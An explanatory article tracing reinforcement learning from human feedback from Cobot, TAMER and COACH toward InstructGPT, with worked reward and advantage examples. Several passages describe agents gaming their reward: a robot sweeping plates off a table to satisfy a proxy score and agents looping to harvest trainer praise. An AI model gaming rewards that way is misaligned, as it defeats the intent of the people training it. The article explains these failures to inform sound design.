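# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from TAMER and COACH to ChatGPT

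## What it means to train a machine on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine to act in ways that people approve of. In most versions, the machine learns from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would score a behaviour or a text. Researchers first tried the idea on game-playing programs and robots, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify, which arise wherever a person judges the result.

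*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with two household chores, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. To train a robot for either in the usual way, an engineer needs a formula that scores the robot's progress from its sensor readings. It is not clear how to write that formula for a clean table. A rough substitute is easy to write, but the robot can satisfy it in the wrong way. For example, if the score rises as the camera detects fewer objects on the table, a robot can get the highest score by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

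Showing the robot what to do avoids the need for a formula, but only works if somebody can perform the task. A person can guide a robot arm through wiping, but steering a machine with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one is harder. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. Few people could demonstrate this with the robot's limbs, but anyone who watches the video can tell whether it flipped. RLHF is meant for tasks like this, where people can recognise good behaviour but can neither write it down nor demonstrate it.

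### A robot on four squares

Reinforcement learning is the part of the method that uses scores to change behaviour. *Part 1*, the opening page of OpenAI's tutorial on the subject, states the premise that rewarding or punishing an agent for a behaviour makes it more or less likely to repeat that behaviour. An agent is anything that acts, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model.

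Suppose a robot starts in the south-west corner of a floor of four squares, two by two, and its charger is in the north-east corner. The north-west square is dry and the south-east square is wet. The robot can move north or east, one square at a time, and cannot leave the floor. It earns 10 points for stepping onto the charger, which ends the run. It loses 4 points for stepping onto the wet square and earns nothing for stepping onto the dry square.

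The square the robot stands on is the **state**, and a move is an **action**. The points for one step are the **reward**. The **policy** is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. An untrained robot's policy might give each of the two moves at the start a probability of one half. On the two middle squares only one move is open, so its probability is 1.

What the robot should maximise is the **return**, the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counted for less. The **discount factor**, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. A reward one step later counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps later γ² times, and so on:

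return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, going north first yields 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going east first yields −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Discounting makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later. It also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

A set-up like this is called a **Markov decision process**. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Many textbooks also include the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Every move on this floor succeeds, but on a slippery floor a move north might work four times in five, and the agent would then look for the policy with the highest average return.

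Three more quantities describe how good a situation or a move is. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the policy also chooses the first move. The **advantage** is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

At the start square, Q is 9 for north and 5 for east. For the coin-tossing robot, V is the average of the two, 7. If the robot goes north nine times in ten after some training, V rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, and both advantages change.

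| First move | Q | Advantage for the coin-tosser (V = 7) | Advantage after some training (V = 8.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | +2 | +0.4 |
| East | 5 | −2 | −3.6 |

Going north is worth 9 throughout, but its advantage shrinks as the robot does it more often, and is zero for a robot that always goes north. People who praise a learner for improving, and stop once the good behaviour is routine, give feedback that looks more like an advantage than a reward. The 2017 algorithm COACH is based on this observation.

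### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A policy for four squares fits in a small table, but the policies of modern robots and language models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers.

In supervised learning, the training data pair each input with a correct answer, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times, each time on a fresh batch of examples.

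A single parameter, θ, is enough for the robot's policy. The probability of going north from the start is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), so θ = 0 is a coin toss. A person then demonstrates going north from the start. The standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for the demonstrated move, which is 0.69 for a coin toss. Its slope at that point is −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises from 0 to 0.25, the probability of north rises from 50 to 56 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.58. This is imitation learning, a form of supervised learning in which the correct answers are somebody's actions.

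In reinforcement learning, the robot has no demonstrated move to copy. It tosses its coin, goes east through the wet square and finishes with a return of 5. This is 2 less than its policy earns on average, so the advantage is −2, though in practice the algorithm has to estimate the advantage from earlier runs. Policy gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, multiply the advantage by the slope of the log-probability of the move that the robot made (−0.5 for east), which gives +1. With the same step size, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of north to 62 per cent. The robot learns from the score only that east went worse than usual, so with a dozen possible moves it would still have to find the best one by trying them.

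Imitation needs a person who can do the task, and it pulls the learner towards that person's performance, including its faults. Reinforcement learning needs only a score and can find behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, but it requires much trial and error. Christiano and colleagues describe systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score every step would take far too much time. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements, trained a reward model on them and used the model to score the learner's behaviour.

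### A machine that continues text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, often a short word but sometimes part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary often contains about 50,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

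Training such a model is supervised learning without a labeller, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design, and takes in up to 2,048 tokens at once. About 60 per cent of its training examples came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22 per cent from a more selective collection of web pages, 8 per cent from each of two collections of books, and 3 per cent from English Wikipedia. Relative to their size, Brown and colleagues drew more heavily on the sources they thought better, so the training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the web crawl. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

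Predicting text is a different task from following instructions. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. When a user asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the model may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the Big Bang. Leike explains in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as "if this was text on a random webpage". On a webpage, such a request could easily belong to a list of exercises or essay topics, where it would usually be followed by another item, so the continuation is a reasonable prediction even though it is useless as a reply.

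*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of this. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate this behaviour, so the example doesn't show how often it happens. They report that GPT-3 answered another of their prompts, a question about some code, about half the time.

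The base model often had the ability already. Brown and colleagues could often get better results without further training by putting worked examples into the prompt. One of their tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76 per cent with no examples and 86 per cent with several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. Without examples, the prompt doesn't show that the answer must be one word that ends the sentence, so the model spreads its probability over other ways the passage might continue. A single example lowered accuracy to 72.5 per cent. At least on this test, much of the model's apparent lack of ability came from prompts that didn't make the task clear. Still, few users want to write out a set of examples before every question.

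Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a task by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The gradient steps change the model's parameters, whereas examples in a prompt do not. Brown and colleagues, who did not fine-tune GPT-3 themselves, wrote that the typical dataset has thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a single task. When the examples are answers that people have written to users' requests, fine-tuning is imitation again, and somebody has to be able to write a good answer to each request.

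Reinforcement learning can use judgements instead, and the terms from the four-squares example also apply to text. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action, chosen from some 50,000 options rather than two. Ouyang and colleagues treat each exchange as a very short run in which the model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the run ends. Nobody has a formula for a good explanation of the Moon landing, but most adults could read two attempts and say which one they would rather give to a child.

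The method took shape over fourteen years. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone proposed TAMER, in which a person scores an agent's actions while it acts. James MacGlashan and colleagues published COACH in 2017, and in the same year Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the comparison method to text in 2019. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models that write summaries in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. It released ChatGPT that November.

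## Teaching an agent with button presses: TAMER

Eight years before TAMER, people were rewarding and punishing a program called Cobot. It lived in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world whose users chat, play word games and act out emotions by typing verbs. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes how the program was allowed to act on its own initiative from May to October 2000. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions, such as raising a topic of conversation, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet. Anyone present could respond by typing "reward" or "punish", or with a hug or a spank, which counted for less.

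Isbell and colleagues used these signals as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. The program credited each signal to its latest action, passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, and adjusted its policy to increase its total long-run reward. It learned a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of the users present, so that one enthusiastic user could not determine its behaviour for everyone.

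Cobot took 63,123 actions over five months, and about one in twenty drew feedback. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, and for most users the program learned hardly any preference. One user responded to 594 actions. Cobot's policy for that user had a 0.99 probability of choosing "roll calls", a game in which people sign up to a stated sentiment.

Yet the average reward fell over the five months, even from that user. In most reinforcement learning, this would mean that the program was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues blamed boredom with behaviour that had once been novel, and also noticed that satisfied users stop giving feedback. Feedback was already scarce. In a longer account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006), Isbell, Kearns and colleagues put it at under 700 examples a month and argued that users would lose interest unless they quickly saw an effect.

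People also use a reward button in ways its designers did not intend. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot learned from the sum of the person's reward and a programmed reward. Many of the people's signals were meant to guide the robot's next action, but the algorithm treated all of them as feedback on what it had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept guidance as well, and it learned significantly better in a second user study.

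### Circling for praise

Trainers also tend to praise more than they punish. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained agents by pressing keys, and all but one had given more praise than punishment in total. In Thomaz and Breazeal's study, 16 of 18 people praised more often than they punished even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent usually performed worst.

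This is a problem for an agent that adds up future reward. Suppose a robot can walk in a circle, and the trainer praises its good turns but does not punish every bad one, so the robot earns half a point per step on average. It could instead walk ten steps to its goal and earn a full point for each, after which the run ends. Without discounting, the walk is worth 10 points, while the value of circling grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points and the walk about 9.6. A robot that maximises its return will therefore keep circling, even if reaching the goal earned it 30 extra points.

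Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Heavier discounting can remove it. With the numbers above, reaching the goal becomes the better choice once the discount factor falls below about 0.93. Earlier researchers had discounted heavily, but apparently no one had pointed out the pattern. Knox and Stone (2014) note in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that Cobot used a factor of 0.7 and Thomaz and Breazeal's robot 0.75, whereas designers who code the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9.

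### From a key press to a choice of action

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, uses a discount factor of 0, the lowest possible value. It removes the coded reward from the task, leaving the trainer as the only judge of good behaviour. The agent acts while the trainer watches and presses one key for good, another for bad, or neither. Each action that draws a response becomes a training example, from which the agent learns a reward model by supervised learning. At each step, the agent predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction.

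Knox and Stone designed TAMER to ignore future feedback because people already judge a move by where they expect it to lead. A chess program with a coded reward typically gets nothing until the game ends, and then has to work out which of its moves lost the game. A person watching can object to a bad move immediately. If the trainer considers long-term consequences with each press, the agent can rank actions by their predicted feedback without adding up later presses. The argument depends on the trainer understanding the task well enough to foresee those consequences.

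Their first test was Tetris, in which shapes made of four blocks fall into a grid and a row disappears when it is full. The agent chose where each piece would land. Knox and Stone described the board by 22 numbers, called features, which included the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). They described a placement by how much it changed each feature. The model multiplies each change, Δfᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results:

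predicted feedback = w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ + …

After feedback h, it corrects every weight in proportion to its error:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + α × (h − predicted feedback) × Δfᵢ

Here α is the step size.

In a simplified example, the model has two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, with both weights at zero and a step size of 0.1. The agent places a piece that adds 2 holes and 1 row of height, and the trainer presses the key for bad, which counts as −1. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1. The weight for holes becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the weight for height becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1.

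Now the next piece falls, and the agent can choose among three placements:

| Placement | Change in holes | Change in height | Predicted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | +1 | −0.1 |

The agent picks C. The trainer has never commented on B or C, but the weights learned from the first placement also apply to their features. If the trainer now praises C with +1, the error is 1.1 and the weight for height rises to +0.01. The trainer may only have meant that C was the best of a poor set, but the model now predicts slight approval for building higher. The trainer has to correct mistakes of this kind with further feedback.

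When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER doesn't update its model, since silence may mean that the trainer is content or has stopped paying attention. The agent also doesn't explore by making random moves. It tries something new when punishment lowers the model's prediction for a bad action below that for another action. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, though they had not tested this, so they wanted a model that keeps adjusting and gives more weight to recent feedback.

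### Nine trainers and a game of Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five were well versed in artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. None knew what features the agent used or how it learned. Their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further.

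Knox and Stone set this beside published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

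The last two methods try many settings of the weights over whole games and keep the ones that score best. They learn nothing for a hundred games or more and then clear thousands of times as many lines as TAMER. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER's performance was limited by its small corrections of constant size, since other algorithms that learn this way also do badly at Tetris. They also raised the possibility that a weighted sum of these features can describe an excellent policy but cannot accurately describe a person's feedback.

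TAMER's early lead is real, but the comparison counts games and leaves out human effort, and each trainer had practised on two earlier agents before training the one that was scored. A version of relational reinforcement learning had also come fairly close, reaching about 42 lines by the third game, but its designers rejected it because it had lost its skill by the fifth. The zero for policy iteration also looks too low. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone repeat the table but write in the text that this method starts from hand-set weights that clear about 30 lines a game.

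### Feedback that arrives late

In Tetris, the trainer has more than a second to react to each piece. In faster tasks, the agent has taken several more actions by the time a person presses a key. The 2009 study addressed this problem in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car took a new action about every 150 milliseconds.

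Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the recent past. They assumed that the trainer was responding to a single action, and that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The share of credit for an action is then the probability that the trainer meant it. Suppose a press arrives just as an action ends:

| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Share of credit |
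|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s before the press | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The algorithm multiplies each action's features by that action's share of the credit, adds up the results and uses the sum as one training example. Some credit goes to actions the trainer did not mean to judge. With enough presses these errors should partly cancel, because the intended action gets a share each time while the actions around it vary.

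Nineteen people each trained the car for three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns action values from a coded reward, here −1 for every time step until the car reached the top. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over 3 attempts and another over 20. On average, TAMER's cars reached the top sooner than the first version throughout. They were faster than the second for the first five attempts and about equal after that. The five best trainers' cars beat both versions, while the five worst trainers' cars were somewhat slower than the second. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. TAMER's advantage was much smaller than in Tetris, but this time it was compared with an algorithm known to suit the task.

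### Looking further ahead

In a 2012 study, Knox and Stone used the saved Mountain Car sessions to directly test the choice to ignore future reward. They used each of the 19 reward models that the trainers had produced as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. They varied the discount factor from 0 to 1 and gave each agent 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps each. The agents ended with the worst possible score under all 19 models when the factor was 1, and under 18 when it was 0.99. The failing agents collected more predicted praise than the successful ones. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with a factor of 1, and all five were moving in loops.

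These trainers had been teaching agents that considered only the next button press, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained a simulated robot on a grid while it used the discount factor being tested. Heavy discounting again worked better.

The drawback of short-sightedness is that a model of step-by-step approval contains a policy but not its purpose. If something blocks the route the trainer taught, an agent that values reaching the goal can look for another, while a TAMER agent has only the trainer's opinion of moves along the old one. In a 2014 study, Knox and Stone found a way to keep the longer view in simple tasks. They changed tasks that ended at the goal so that they continued afterwards, and reaching the goal no longer cut off the trainer's praise. A new algorithm, VI-TAMER,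 then learned successfully from human reward while valuing the distant future, which Knox and Stone report as the first success of its kind.

VI-TAMER repeatedly recalculates the value of every state, which is practical only when there are few states. Knox and Stone also tried updating mainly the states close to the agent, as a larger task would require. The surplus of praise then caused trouble again, even in tasks without an end. For most larger tasks, it was still safer for the agent to consider only the next button press.

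### Adding a coded reward

A trainer's feedback is informative but flawed, since people make mistakes, get bored and settle for low standards. A coded reward, where one exists, defines good performance exactly but often gives the agent little information until late in the task. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways to use both, under the name TAMER+RL. They took two of the Mountain Car reward models, one from a mid-ranked trainer and one from the best, and used each to help Sarsa learn over 500 attempts.

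The most effective method influenced only the choice of action. The agent took the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + weight × predicted feedback

where Q is Sarsa's own estimate of the action value. Sarsa went on updating Q from the coded reward alone. The weight shrank by 2 per cent after each attempt, so after 100 attempts about 13 per cent of it remained. The trainer's opinion thus steered the car early on, when Sarsa knew nothing, and faded as its estimates improved. With the typical trainer's model, this method beat both Sarsa and TAMER alone, in total reward and over the last 100 attempts. The worst method gave the predicted feedback to Sarsa as an extra input, and it did worse than Sarsa alone.

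These gains depended on Sarsa's initial value estimates. Alone, Sarsa did best when these were too high, which led it to try everything. But with that setting, each action the trainer favoured lost value as soon as the agent tried it, so the untried ones looked better. Most of the combined methods needed low initial estimates to work well. Knox and Stone also reported only the best of several weights for each method, on a single task, so it is less certain how much the methods helped than that they did help.

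One of the weaker methods used the model of the trainer's feedback only to judge how good a situation was, regardless of the agent's action, and it barely helped. Knox and Stone inferred that feedback mostly compares the actions available in a situation, which makes it closer to an advantage than to a reward. They acknowledged that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use the value of a situation.

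### Deep TAMER

All of these agents relied on a short list of features hand-picked for the task. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep, or many-layered, neural network and trained it to play the Atari game Bowling from the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in all. A person who presses a key every second or so cannot supply enough feedback to train a large network from scratch, so the researchers first trained part of it without human feedback. That part learned to compress images from random play into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the picture. The trainer's feedback then had to adjust only the small network that turned those 100 numbers into predictions.

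They also used each signal more than once. The program stored all the feedback, typically about 1,000 signals in a session. It trained on each new signal when it arrived and on samples from the store every ten time steps. The window for assigning credit ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the press, much wider than in Mountain Car.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after 10 minutes of practice. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and the score of a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine trainers finished with an agent that played better than they did. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also failed in 15 minutes, and earlier work had found that even 50 to 100 million training steps had not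 produced a successful policy. Warnell and colleagues thought this was probably because the game awards points so rarely.

Each trainer had played only two games, so their scores were easy to beat, and the comparison with the algorithms is more informative. A session lasted about 18,000 steps, at about 20 steps a second, and the program ran on an ordinary laptop. Christiano and colleagues' method, published the same year, needed around 10 million steps in a simulator while people compared clips. However, Deep TAMER had learned this quickly on only one game, which had four actions and in which an onlooker can easily tell a good throw from a bad one.

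Reusing old feedback also assumes that the trainer would still give it. That may be true over 15 minutes of bowling, but if trainers raise their standards or stop praising what the agent already does well, their old feedback no longer matches their views. The original TAMER did not store feedback for reuse, but MacGlashan and colleagues found that, over longer training on a robot, it forgot behaviour it had already learned.

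## Feedback that depends on how the learner is doing: COACH

TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action, which works best if an action keeps getting the same feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued that people instead judge an action against what the learner has been doing lately, and called such feedback policy-dependent. Wang (2020), a co-author, gives an example from school in a doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*. A grade of B may delight a student who usually gets a C but disappoint one who usually gets an A+.

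There were hints in earlier studies that trainers' feedback depends on how the learner is doing. Cobot's users and many TAMER trainers gave less feedback as training went on, as they would if they were judging improvement. But bored or tired trainers would also give less feedback, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for a switch from punishing an action to praising it, which fatigue could not explain.

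### A virtual dog takes a detour

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, trained a virtual dog on a small grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight across the green squares, "alright" dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants learned at the start which kind of dog they had and saw examples of its behaviour.

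After every step, they gave feedback with a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, and praise and treats on the other. Each person trained a dog for three episodes, or runs from the start to the goal. The feedback had no effect, because the researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. The first two episodes differed between groups, but in the third every dog was "alright". MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of that last episode:

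| First two episodes | Last episode | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people rewarded the step when the dog had behaved badly before and punished it otherwise. Feedback from the group with the improving dog differed significantly from that of each other group. Responses varied widely within every group, and some people punished even the improving dog.

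The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but the results don't quite fit a simple comparison with that behaviour. The unchanged dog had the lowest mean feedback, though not significantly lower than the worsening dog's. Under a simple comparison, the unchanged dog would get feedback near zero and the worsening dog would get the harshest. Wang suggests that trainers may become disappointed with a learner that stays at the same level, which would mean they also hold it to a standard it has yet to reach.

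### Praise as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, as a model of this feedback. Suppose a learner has three actions, worth 0, 1 and 2:

| The learner's habit | Average value | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
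| Always the middle | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always the best | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The value of the middle action stays at 1. If the trainer's feedback follows the advantage, a learner that has always picked the worst action gets +1 for trying the middle one, while a learner that has always picked the best action gets −1 for it.

Specialists in behaviour analysis, the field behind much animal training, teach trainers to give this kind of feedback. Trainers praise a good action less as the learner adopts it, and give more feedback for a large improvement than for a small one. They may praise a mediocre action while it is a step forward and punish it later. Feedback equal to the advantage follows the same pattern. It also removes the incentive to walk in circles for praise, because the advantages of a policy's own actions average to zero.

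The argument also applies to training signals that don't come from people. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), any signal that measures behaviour relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

### From the policy gradient to COACH

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second component that estimates how good the policy's actions are. In COACH, the human trainer acts as the critic, so the algorithm doesn't need this second component.

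The derivation starts from a result that Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999. Let ρ be the expected return from the start and θ the policy's parameters. The slope of ρ with respect to θ is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the rate at which that probability changes with the parameters θ. The weight d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. Moving θ along this slope makes actions with high values more likely, especially in the states that matter most to the return.

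A learner cannot calculate these sums without knowing Q for every action, but it can sample them by acting. If it visits states in proportion to d(s), each visit supplies one term of the outer sum. It picks action a with probability π(s, a), so likely actions turn up more often than the inner sum requires. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this:

change in θ = α × (∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)) × Q(s, a)

where α is the step size.

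Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) leaves the average change the same. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their slopes add up to 0, and any number that is the same for every action cancels out. Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage. If the trainer's feedback, f, equals the advantage on average, it can take the advantage's place:

change in θ = α × (∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)) × f

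The coin-tossing robot on four squares goes east onto the wet square, and the trainer presses −1. The ratio in brackets is the slope of the log-probability, which is −0.5 for east. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.25, and the probability of going north rises from 50 to 56 per cent. When the trainer presses nothing, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

### What the trainer has to get right

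The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to reaching a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH reaches one if the trainer's feedback averages out to Q, or to Q minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state, such as V. To give exactly this feedback, a trainer would have to know the learner's policy, but in practice people estimate it from the learner's behavior. The trainer would also have to grade actions in the right proportions, although a button press often conveys little more than good or bad.

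Random errors in the feedback should cancel out over time, since the result depends only on the average. People's errors may not cancel out this way. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compared the live feedback of 50 people with what agents were doing in three games, and found no clear relation between the two for most of the people. They gave very different scores to near-identical behaviour at different moments of the same run.

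The original algorithm also departs from the formula it was based on. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, pointed out that COACH weights late and early steps in an episode equally, whereas d(s) discounts later visits. In their example, going left yields 4 points and then 10, while going right yields 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Going right is better when the discount factor is below 0.6, but if the trainer gives these points as feedback, COACH can still learn to go left because it counts later rewards in full.

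Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, scales each update by the discount factor raised to the power of the number of steps so far. They proved that it converges when feedback is a one-step reward, a verdict on whether the action was correct, or an advantage. Shah and colleagues accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument for the original COACH when feedback is an advantage, so their objection to it matters less if trainers do give advantages. One-step rewards are probably rare in practice. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people use feedback to reinforce behaviour or to communicate what they want, and their results favoured communication.

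### Real-time COACH

The basic update credits feedback to a single action. But a robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds has taken several more by the time its trainer reacts, as in Mountain Car. MacGlashan and colleagues' Real-time COACH therefore credits feedback to what the robot was doing a fixed number of steps earlier, which they set to six, or about 0.2 seconds.

An **eligibility trace** extends the credit further back. It is a running total, e, of the slopes for recent actions, which fades at every step:

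new e = λ × e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

change in θ = α × f × e

Here s and a are the state and action from six steps before, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the trace fades. With λ = 0, feedback affects only one action. With λ = 0.95, an action gets about a fifth as much credit as one taken a second later. With λ = 0.9999, an action gets more than four fifths as much credit as one taken a minute later.

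Real-time COACH keeps several traces, and the trainer's signal can determine which one it uses, so one button can correct a brief movement while another rewards a long sequence. Trainers can also press repeatedly to give stronger feedback, because the algorithm adds the presses together. Wang reports that some people in a pilot study gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning. A trace makes such instability more likely when each press conveys only whether the advantage is positive or negative.

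### Three simulated trainers

To see how much the style of feedback matters, MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the human trainer with a program. The learner had to cross a grid of 8 by 5 squares from one corner to another. The goal was worth 5 points, and each of the six squares directly between the corners cost 1 point, so the best route went around them. The researchers compared COACH and TAMER with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each style of feedback:

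| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** only the points above | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace, reasonably with one |
| **Action:** also +1 for each correct move | Did poorly, looping to collect praise | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| **Improvement:** the advantage under the learner's current policy | Mostly did poorly, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Did very badly at first, and 29% of runs timed out in all 100 episodes | Did best |

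TAMER had a small lead when a correct move always earned the same praise, as its design assumes. With improvement feedback, TAMER's median run came closer to COACH's after about ten episodes. The median does not show the runs that never reached the goal within the 1,000-step limit.

The improvement test was close to ideal for COACH, because the program used the learner's actual policy to calculate the advantage exactly. The researchers also simplified TAMER. According to the formula in their paper, their version added each new signal, multiplied by a step size, to a running estimate, whereas the original moves its prediction towards the latest signal. The 29 per cent failure rate may therefore not apply to the original TAMER. Shah and colleagues later tested the original update on another grid, and it also had difficulty with advantage feedback, though they ran each algorithm only ten times.

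Few people would respond to every step, so Wang also varied how often the program gave improvement feedback. COACH performed about equally well when feedback followed at least 30 per cent of steps, but TAMER did not converge when feedback followed fewer than 60 per cent.

### Five behaviours for a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a pink ball and a cylinder. The trainer could give feedback of −1, +1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The trainer taught three behaviours directly: following the ball, keeping a distance from it by approaching or backing away, and hiding from it. The robot learned from hand-designed image features.

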